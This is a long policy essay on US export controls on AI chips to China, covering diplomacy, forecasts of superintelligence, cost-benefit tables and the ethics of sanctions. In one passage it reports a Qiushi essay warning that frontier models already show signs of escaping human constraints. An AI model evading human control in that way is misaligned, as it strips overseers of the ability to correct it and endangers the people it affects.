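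This record favours the parity argument for limits on the weapons themselves, but other things had changed too. Spy satellites had made it possible to count missile silos, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments. There is not yet a comparably good way to verify limits on AI. Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show whether it is training a frontier model or serving customers.

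Pressure did work later, though slowly. In 1979 NATO decided to put new medium-range missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but returned in 1985. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that kind, which required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many as the United States. But NATO had said from the start what it would give up in return, which American officials have not done with chip controls.

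Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much a lead matters. Once each superpower could destroy the other, extra warheads added little, so each could give some up without losing much. If AI can build better AI, a lead might keep growing, and the leader would have much less reason to stop and bargain.

### US-China AI diplomacy in 2026

The US and China had reached one agreement on AI while the chip controls were in force, and it did not require either country to give up anything it wanted. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

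Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Three Chinese researchers told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. An editorial in the same paper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI that only appeared to be about safety (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering would disrupt global governance of AI. Some of this was surely for show, because Chinese officials object to every chip control, but Amodei did ask for both cooperation and containment, as the researchers said.

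Trump attacked the essay from the other side, calling the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, still urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and their governments agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

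Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the incident channel to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng the weekend before. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to An ninh Thủ đô. Trump said the leaders had spent little time discussing AI, and that much of that time went to his new name for it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control". Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

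The hotline shows that four years of controls had not made every agreement impossible. It isn't good evidence that controls help, because the United States was then allowing H200 sales to China and had not yet cut off Chinese access to rented chips. Like the 1963 hotline, it did not limit what either country could build.

The two governments had set their next AI exchange for November, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the leaders' meeting expected that month in Shenzhen. The administration announced its rule on remote access as Trump set off for that meeting, which someone who believes chip controls give the US leverage could consider good timing. But China's commerce ministry considered the rule a departure from what the two presidents had agreed, so Beijing evidently treats chip policy and cooperation on AI as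 linked.

Even so, public concern about AI risk grew in China that month. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes an agreement more plausible, since a government that fears AI has its own reason to slow down. But that government could still refuse terms that leave the most dangerous systems in American hands.

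### Whether export controls are "AI safety"

GovAI researcher Zilan Qian has argued that Americans shouldn't call export controls "AI safety". An undated reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, summarises Qian's argument that American researchers describe their work on controls to Chinese colleagues as safety work, and that some assume the colleagues will support it or even help. In Qian's view, the colleagues then come to think "safety" means holding China back, which makes it harder to talk to them about testing models or preventing accidents.

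The reply accepts that this happens, but attributes it to researchers misunderstanding the controls and to supporters' mixed motives. It argues that everyone faces less risk when fewer countries have very powerful AI, just as they do when fewer countries have nuclear weapons. People can agree on that and still disagree about who should hold the power, so an American shouldn't expect a Chinese researcher to help.

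The reply ranks the options by analogy with nuclear weapons: preventing their spread while cooperating on safety is best, prevention alone is second, and cooperation alone is worst. It adds that different organisations can do the two jobs, so RAND can work on controls while METR, which evaluates AI models, or Concordia talks to Chinese developers. It also describes as condescending the idea that Chinese companies would take no safety measures without Western help.

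The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call export controls safety work, and Qian is right to object to the name. It suggests that the controls serve everyone, while the reply concedes that they create winners and losers. As Qian's argument would predict, Global Times dismissed an essay about losing control of AI as containment in disguise. The reply is more convincing in arguing that controls and cooperation can coexist, as they did in Lima in 2024 and in Washington in September. But neither side gave up much in those agreements, so they provide little evidence about whether China would accept limits on its best models.

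The reply also concedes more to Qian than its title suggests. It argues that controls on Chinese frontier models hamper cooperation unnecessarily, because models aren't yet dangerous enough to justify them. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws makes that claim about danger harder to defend. The reply proposes stopping all chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The chips' owners could still switch them off, and Chinese developers could keep building competitive models. American policy at the end of 2026 is closer to the reverse, with case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China and new limits on renting.

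## How much weight slowing should get, and which policies follow

The value of a few months' delay largely determines whether the United States should sell or rent chips to China, or do neither. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks once argued against slowing American developers because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". But he also wanted to sell China chips. By his own reasoning, the months those chips would save Chinese developers matter too, so he would need to show that the sales hold China back more in some other way.

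### Three questions about the future of AI

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, by then at Harvard, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government, tried to show how such choices depend on forecasts. In their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they ask three questions. Will AI keep accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long period? Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American models and concentrate on using them? They consider two answers to each question, which gives eight possible worlds.

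In the four worlds where China is racing, they give this advice on export controls:

| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI heads for superintelligence | Tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as officials can enforce them | Chip controls are useless if China has a good alternative to American chips; otherwise they buy some time |
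| AI levels off | Keep controls to slow China, without getting in the way of American AI abroad | Controls achieve less, and in extreme cases hurt the effort to spread American systems |

So the strictest policy is right in only one of the eight worlds. If superintelligence is coming but China isn't racing and copying is hard, for example, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow its own developers for safety. Sullivan was much less cautious in 2022, when he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" and attached no such conditions.

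They don't say which world they consider most likely. They advise officials to pick one as a base case, guard against the most dangerous ones, and look for policies that work in several worlds or that a later government can undo. Sullivan himself was certain about the H200, and called the decision to sell it "nuts". That is consistent with the advice if he sees a race to superintelligence as a serious risk. The United States can't take back a chip after a sale, but it can refuse to sell this year and sell next year instead. Refusing isn't completely reversible either, since a Chinese company that has moved its software to Huawei's chips may not come back.

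There is some evidence that China is not racing, or that racing is not its main aim. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficient models, adoption and robots than in artificial general intelligence. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries by 2030. But Brookings lists the shortage of compute among the reasons for these priorities. China may be holding back partly because of the controls, in which case it could start racing if the United States lifted them.

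In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". In his account, China accepts models one or two years behind America's and tries to win by using them sooner in factories, drones and weapons. He calls this practical, but thinks it fails if American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still approaching that level.

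### The reply from Brookings

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) uses Sullivan and Feldman's framework to reach the opposite conclusion about the H200. It argues that making models larger has "hit a wall" and that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. Unless superintelligence is near, it argues, strict controls would mostly shut American companies out of the top of the world's largest chip market and leave that segment to Chinese suppliers.

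The forecast now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

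The Brookings argument still holds in part, because the case for the strictest controls would be weaker if progress did level off. Even then, Sullivan and Feldman would keep some controls as long as breakthroughs were hard to copy, so a plateau alone would not justify selling the H200.

### Whether a small lead grows or fades

In 1965 the British mathematician Jack Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself and far surpasses human intelligence. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports that many people infer that the first country to reach this point would have an unassailable lead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains how this could happen without any new chips. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run vastly more AI researchers than it has human staff, and they could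 find better training methods for the hardware it already owns.

A lead might matter more once AI does most AI research, because the faster AI improves, the more progress a given delay represents. Suppose an American company's research becomes five times as fast at that point, and a Chinese company gets there six months later. In those six months, the American company makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old speed. After that, both companies move at the new speed, so the Chinese company is still six months behind, but the gap between their models has grown from six months of progress at the old speed to 30. If research only doubles in speed, the gap grows to 12 months.

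In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination. A Lowy Institute commentary is sceptical that AI will give any country such an advantage. A smaller lead could still matter a great deal. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that every month of lead also matters for safety, for much the same reason Anthropic gives.

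*Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect the reverse. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor with access to GPT-8 can use it to train GPT-9 without having paid for GPT-6 or GPT-7. Self-improving AI would then help the follower at least as much as the leader. Whitfill adds that companies are more likely to keep their best models for internal use, which would make it much harder for a competitor to do this.

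Chinese developers do seem to copy most successfully in coding, which matters most here because AI research is mostly software work. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax focused on coding by AI agents. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer still sees the code it writes and most of the steps it takes, and can run tests to check which answers are worth learning from.

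American companies' leads over each other have also been short so far. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has lasted much more than three months. The US lead over China has been steadier. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that national leads also disappear within months, citing a US-China gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but those percentages, like the 2.7% from Stanford, make the two countries look closer than they are. All of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when AI does most of it.

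*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), makes the disagreement more precise by modeling two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, use of AI, and hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, companies learn from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation by the follower and delays in new investment work against this cycle. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some early leads faded and others grew into overwhelming dominance, depending on which forces were stronger.

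In the model, self-improving AI was enough to produce that dominance but wasn't necessary, because profits and experience could compound by themselves. So a lead might last even without runaway self-improvement. We can't tell from the model which case applies to the real world. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and will reliably do what companies intend, which leaves out the dangers that worry Dario Amodei most. Sytsma finds that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If that is right, China has good reason to respond to controls early and forcefully.

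### If adoption matters more than being first

Jeffrey Ding thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a sprint to artificial general intelligence with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spread AI throughout their economies over decades. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), he named Sullivan as an example of the sprint view.

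Ding argues from earlier technologies that changed many industries. Electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, because other inventions had to come first. Britain led in steam power, but the United States and Germany later overtook it. America beat Japan in computing by getting computers into more of its economy. The countries that did best trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and connected universities with small companies. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will hardly affect which country is stronger in 2050.

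He also expects the United States to do well in such a contest. He told UBS that the country has "a much larger margin to fail", because Chinese businesses trail in digitising their records and are less willing to pay for AI. The American policies that worry him most are the limits on foreign students and the cuts to higher education.

Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, agrees that adoption is what counts but is less confident about America. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says the controls have slowed China's leading language-model developers. They have also created a "sense of urgency", and Chinese chipmakers' share of China's AI chip market has risen from under 10% to nearly 50% in three years. Chen worries that Huawei and DeepSeek will build a complete system together and export it to poorer countries. China also has the suppliers and factories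 to put AI into robots on a large scale, if researchers can solve the remaining technical problems.

Their argument lowers the value of a lead more than it lowers the value of chip controls. Lennart Heim expected the controls to hurt China's use of AI more than the quality of its best models. If adoption decides the contest, a chip shortage that keeps Chinese factories from running AI could matter more than a delay to the next DeepSeek model. Ding would presumably answer that weak demand already limits Chinese adoption, so a chip shortage would change little. His view also assumes that nothing like superintelligence arrives during the decades that adoption takes.

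### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show which of these disagreements matters most. Suppose the United States stops selling China the H200 and strictly enforces its rule on remote access. The example includes only US gains and losses, in billions of dollars.

The example assumes that the rule delays China's best models by three months. This is based partly on ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which estimates that by the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay Chinese developers in reaching a given level of frontier compute by a little over a month. Stopping six tenths would delay them by a little over six months. The example uses a shorter delay because copying would let them recover some of that time.

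A month of delay is worth perhaps $100 billion if superintelligence arrives around 2028, and $5 billion if AI levels off. Nobody knows the real values, and the $100 billion figure could easily be ten times too low or too high.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in one quarter suggests that the controls cost about $10 billion a year, or $20 billion over two years. Chinese retaliation, such as new limits on rare earths, costs another $30 billion. The controls also leave Chinese chipmakers with their home market to themselves, so Chinese AI is four months further along in the 2030s than it would otherwise have been.

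| | Superintelligence around 2028 | AI levels off | Superintelligence in the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' delay now | +300 | +15 | +15 |
| Lost revenue | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Retaliation | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| China four months further along in the 2030s | 0 | −20 | −400 |
| **Total** | **+250** | **−55** | **−435** |

If the contest is over by the 2030s, as the first column assumes, the four-month gain in that decade costs nothing. In the last column, each of those months falls in the critical period and costs $100 billion, while the delay comes too early to be worth much.

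Someone who sees a 30% chance of the first outcome and a 70% chance of the second should support the controls:

0.3 × 250 − 0.7 × 55 = +36.5

The verdict reverses if the chance of early superintelligence falls below about 18%, or if the value of a month in the first column is halved, which brings the result to −8.5. Doubling the cost of retaliation only reduces the result to 6.5, and raising the lost revenue from $20 billion to $50 billion doesn't reverse the verdict either. Nvidia's lost revenue is therefore one of the less important numbers. It may even be close to zero while chips are scarce. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Nvidia has reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newest chips to meet American demand.

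The date of superintelligence matters as much as its probability. If the same person moves 10 points from the second column to the third, the result drops to −1.5. Amodei expects the critical period by 2030, so he can largely ignore the last column. Someone who is equally sure superintelligence is coming but expects it in 2035 should worry much more about China's own chips.

That worry would shrink if the United States could keep China from making better chips. If controls on chipmaking tools cut China's gain in the 2030s from four months to two, the same mix of forecasts (30%, 60% and 10%) would give +24.5 instead of −1.5.

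### Refusing chips, selling older ones or capping the number

A ban on all AI chip exports to China is the policy that gives slowing the most weight. The Institute for Progress estimated that if the United States imposed one in 2026 and nobody smuggled any chips, America would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be about 10, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a ban would lose most of its benefit if officials didn't enforce it.

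Denial has less effect on China's other disadvantage, which is having less money. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. At those prices, that budget would buy about one-sixth as much compute. At equal prices it would still buy only a quarter as much, though better access to chips might lead Chinese companies to spend more.

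A government that gives slowing less weight can sell older generations of chips and keep the newest for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 decision as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access". Whether this slows China depends on how good the older chip is and how many China can buy. Nvidia also proposed selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chips. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips, because the buyer could link more of them. The Chinese government could easily pay the difference. B30A sales would have cut America's advantage in new computing power from 31 times to less than 4.

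Weakening each chip achieves little unless the government also limits how many are sold. The January 2026 rule does this for the H200 by tying sales to China to American sales, but a limit on total computing power would control the pace of China's AI development more directly. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in South-east Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese companies rent for frontier work.

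A cap suits someone who is unsure which forecast is right. It allows some revenue and some influence over Chinese software, while limiting the damage if superintelligence is close. But officials have to count chips across many sellers and countries to enforce it, which they have struggled to do.

### Renting instead of selling

Renting out chips is attractive to a government that expects to change its mind, because the owner can end a rental contract but can't recover a chip after selling it. Ending the contract can stop future training on those chips, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

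The amounts of computing power involved are far above what BIS now allows without a licence. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 each, those chips total 540 million, which is 45 times the new threshold of 12 million. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. If each had the same TPP as a B200, their total would be about seven times the threshold.

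Nobody is sure how much of China's computing power is rented. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the share at two-fifths in November 2026. The same newsletter's newer model gives an estimate of about one-fifth of all China's computing power, or a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. This concentration would make a licensing system fairly easy to monitor, at least until customers spread to more sites.

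The government could also move Chinese customers' renting to the United States, where American inspectors would have better access. The November rule already allows this through its gap for data centers on American soil. A deliberate policy would require Chinese customers to use large American cloud companies, which would check who they were and what they were training. This would do little to slow Chinese AI unless the government also limited how much those customers could rent.

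### Chipmaking tools and civilian exemptions

Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly than controls on chips. They have almost no effect on the models China trains in 2027, but they affect how many chips it can make in 2030. In 2024 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* described buying time as the core of American policy. It recommended concentrating on the most sensitive equipment, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and getting allies to agree to new controls before imposing them. When the United States acts alone, Chinese companies can order equipment in bulk from other countries before those countries adopt similar controls.

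The controls seem to be working on the most advanced chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* quotes a CNAS estimate that about 26% of the chips SMIC makes at its 7-nanometre generation work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

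Allies bear much of the cost of controls on chipmaking tools. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, so extending controls beyond the most advanced machines would hurt a Dutch company far more than an American one. But tool controls make sense under more forecasts than a chip ban does. They matter most if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, and they also help someone who wants to sell chips to China and keep it as a customer.

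Exemptions for civilian uses reduce the harm to ordinary Chinese businesses but risk letting frontier training continue under the label of an exempt use. The November rule's exemption for recommendation systems carries this risk. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for recommendations, but it also trains some of China's best models, and the same chips can do both. Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would leave a huge loophole. A narrower exemption could cover only chips that are too weak for training or in clusters too small for it. Officials could then check the hardware without having to know what every customer does with it.

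### Rhodium's two scenarios

On 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group published estimates of what two broad policies would do. In the transactional scenario, Trump bargains with China and Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress withdraw the H200 licences and enforce the rules on smuggling and remote access. The figures show how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad:

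| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027 the difference comes mainly from policy. Rhodium calculates that strict enforcement would double the gap that year, from 6 to 12. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies, as a rule of thumb, that doubling the gap delays Chinese models by about three months (log 2 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.27 years), before accounting for any copying. The worked example assumed about the same delay.

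By 2030, the size of the gap under strict enforcement depends mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows. The gap is more than three times as large under strict enforcement as under bargaining if production grows slowly (17 against 5), but less than twice as large if it grows quickly (5 against 3).

Jensen Huang would be right about the long run only if bans caused fast growth in Chinese production and American chip sales would have prevented it. In the table, strict enforcement with fast production ends at 5 in 2030, the same as bargaining with slow production. Strict enforcement would then gain the United States nothing by 2030, though it would still have produced the larger lead in 2027. But sales are unlikely to make that much difference, given Beijing's limits on imports and Huawei's shortage of memory and chipmaking tools. If that shortage lasts as long as Epoch AI expects,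 the slow-growth column is the better guide.

Rhodium considers both scenarios less likely than a muddled path between them. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the administration from committing to either. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance regardless. In the worked example, suppose loose enforcement cuts the delay from three months to one, while China retaliates and builds its chip industry just as it would have otherwise. The person who gave early superintelligence a 30% chance and a plateau 70% would then go from a gain of 36.5 to a loss of 30.5.

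## Whether it is wrong to hold back another country's technology on purpose

People who weigh the controls usually count only what the United States gains or loses, as in the worked example. Most of the people who bear the other losses live in China and had no part in the decision. A policy can benefit Americans and still be wrong because of the harm it does to those people.

### Who could be harmed

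Patients would lose the most if AI improves medicine as much as its developers expect. A hospital in Henan that gets a better diagnostic system in April instead of January treats three months of patients without it. Nobody has measured these losses, and so far they are probably small. Diagnostic software needs far less compute than frontier training, and at least one Chinese executive says companies that only build applications have barely noticed the restrictions. The losses would grow if AI came to do much of medical research, because the supply of chips would then limit how many treatments Chinese scientists could investigate.

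Researchers in Chinese laboratories already have less compute to test their ideas. The effects on workers are mixed. Engineers at Tencent may have a project postponed, while chipmakers such as Huawei get more orders, and office workers whose jobs are threatened by AI may welcome the delay.

Some of the harm falls outside China. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so a start-up in Nairobi can adapt one without paying an American company. If Chinese developers delay releasing models, or start charging for them to pay for scarce chips, that start-up loses too. Malaysian data centers have also already lost Chinese tenants.

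Some people in China could gain from a slowdown, especially those the security services watch most closely. But the Uyghur who escapes a new surveillance tool for a few months and the patient who waits longer for a drug are usually different people, so the first person's gain doesn't compensate the second.

### Refusing to sell and getting in the way

A baker who refuses to serve a customer leaves her free to try another bakery. If he also threatens to cut off flour to any bakery that serves her, he is obstructing her, and he needs a much better reason for that than for refusing to serve her himself.

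Chip controls stop other parties from trading, though supporters can describe them as a refusal to sell. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese companies that want to buy them, and the US government, which doesn't own the chips, forbids the sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* points out that, legally, a government imposes sanctions on its own citizens. An elected government has the authority to restrict its own companies, so this restriction is fairly easy to defend.

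That authority is weaker abroad, and WilmerHale explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access also binds foreign companies. A Malaysian data center that promised when it bought its chips not to serve Chinese customers has little reason to complain if the United States enforces that promise. A data center that bought its chips while BIS was advising that the regulations did not cover cloud services has a stronger complaint, because the United States changed the terms after the sale.

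The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for them in the export control system. Refusing more chips to a country that passes them on is still a refusal to sell, but import restrictions could hurt Malaysian furniture makers who are uninvolved in the chip trade. Imposing them would be obstruction, because it would harm bystanders to close off a Chinese company's other options, though so far the United States has only said that it will consider doing so.

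In *Economic Statecraft* (2018), the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that governments may use sanctions to protect human rights, including sanctions on third parties who trade with the violators. A company that rents chips to a surveillance contractor in Xinjiang would be a plausible target, but one that rents them to an education start-up in Hangzhou would not, because it isn't contributing to any violation. The November rule treats the two customers alike because both have their headquarters in China, so Fabre's argument supports only part of it.

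Noam Zohar, another philosopher, thinks a government sometimes has a duty to refuse arms sales. In his "clean hands" argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a state becomes an accomplice if it allows weapons sales to a government it suspects of planning human rights violations. The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to sell. This is a good reason to keep American chips out of police projects in Xinjiang. But the United States can avoid complicity by not selling, whatever Dutch or Malaysian companies do. To slow China, it has to stop those companies too, and Zohar's argument doesn't justify that.

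### Double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes this contrast as the common core of the doctrine's later versions. The usual illustration is a pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that some people nearby will die. The doctrine may permit this if the factory is important enough, but it forbids bombing the same people to frighten their government into surrender. A 2022 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, puts President Truman's use of the atomic bomb in the forbidden category because Truman hoped to win the war by killing civilians.

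The article quotes the philosopher Joy Gordon, who thinks sanctions fail for the same reason. Most sanctions are meant to damage an economy so that the government will change its policy. Since these sanctions are meant to work through the damage, the people who impose them can't call it a side effect.

Chip controls mostly work through what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls direct denial of resources. For an official who wants China's army to have fewer chips, the policy works if the chips don't arrive, even if no one in China suffers or protests.

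Slowing civilian AI is still a means to security rather than a side effect. BIS wrote in the November rule, which also applies to civilian companies, that the restrictions will "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Its stated reason was that such models could help with weapons, espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster similarly describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit China's frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes.

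But officials can intend that China lacks an advanced model without intending that patients go without treatment. The patients' loss is a side effect, because the rule would work just as well if Chinese hospitals got equally good medicines from abroad.

Calling the patients' loss a side effect may sound too convenient. A pilot who bombs a city could also claim that he only wants its people to seem dead until the war is over, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to what a person intends that it makes no sense to separate them. The Chinese army and a Chinese drug company may well use the same general model, so withholding it from one withholds it from the other. The patients' loss is still separable as long as they can get the benefits another way, such as through imported drugs or foreign AI services.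 If officials and companies block these too, the excuse becomes much weaker.

In his 1989 revision of the doctrine of double effect, Warren Quinn distinguished using people from removing them as an obstacle, and thought using them was harder to justify. Sanctions use a population when they make it miserable in order to influence its rulers. Export controls that deny a country a capability are closer to removing an obstacle. But the same controls use Chinese companies if a negotiator keeps them in place so that the companies' losses will push Beijing into a concession on rare earths.

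Leverage is therefore harder to justify than denial under Quinn's distinction. But a control imposed for denial might last for decades and do far more harm than one imposed as leverage, which might end after six months, so intention can't settle the matter alone. It still counts heavily against anyone who wants to keep China poor so that it will be weak, because they would be using harm to civilians as the means of weakening it.

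### Tests from just war theory

Most philosophers who have written about sanctions have adapted the tests for a just war. These tests need adjusting for chip controls, which are not acts of war, but they cover considerations that the doctrine of double effect leaves out.

A war needs a just cause, which usually means an actual or imminent attack or extremely serious violations of human rights. Writers who apply this standard strictly to sanctions rule out preventive ones, and chip controls are preventive. In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, a study of the sanctions on Iraq, Gordon objects to punishing a country for having the means to make chemical weapons, since any country that produces medicines or pesticides has those means. Likewise, any country with enough data centers could train a dangerous model, including the United States, which has the most.

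But that standard is too strict for a refusal to sell. It would oblige a country to keep selling shells to a hostile neighbour until the neighbour's tanks reached the border. A risk can be too small to justify bombing a country and still justify refusing to arm it. The risk should be more serious when the item is further from a weapon, and officials need better evidence of danger to withhold memory chips than to withhold missile parts. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* observes that the 2022 rules covered essentially commercial items, several stages earlier in the supply chain than the goods such controls usually cover.

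The next test is necessity, which a policy fails if a less harmful one would work as well. James Pattison's *The Alternatives to War* (2018) compares sanctions with arms embargoes, diplomacy, rewards and other measures, because a measure can look bad in isolation and still be the best one available. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) already uses a milder measure for chips, letting Chinese companies apply for the H200 if they screen their own customers, among other conditions. Screening can keep chips from the army but can't stop it from downloading models, so someone who wants to keep AI from China's military can reasonably call screening insufficient.

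Slowing China's AI development is harder to justify as a way to gain time to make AI safe. A mutual limit would serve that purpose better because it would slow American developers too, and Washington has not offered to lift the controls in return for one. Just war theory doesn't require a government to first try alternatives that would obviously fail. Verification is difficult and Beijing might well refuse, but it is not yet obvious that such an offer would fail.

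Proportionality requires the expected good to outweigh the harm. In the usual version, harm to anyone counts, including people in neutral countries, but the only good that counts is the good that makes up the just cause. By that rule, the US government can count the added security from a delay of perhaps three months as a moral benefit of the policy, but not its 25% share of H200 sales or a larger market for American AI. It has to weigh that security against the losses of Chinese patients, Malaysian landlords and American toolmakers.

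The last test is whether civilians are spared. Gordon compares sanctions to a siege, which hurts children and the sick before it hurts soldiers, because the authorities feed the army first. *A Peaceful Silent Deadly Remedy* (1999), another of Gordon's papers, argues that sanctions in effect target the most vulnerable and least political people. Gordon cites an estimate that the sanctions on Iraq killed 237,000 children under five, compared with about 40,000 Iraqis killed directly in the Gulf War. Such estimates are now in serious doubt. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Iraq's government had rigged the survey behind the best-known estimate, 500,000 child deaths, and that later surveys showed no major rise in child deaths.

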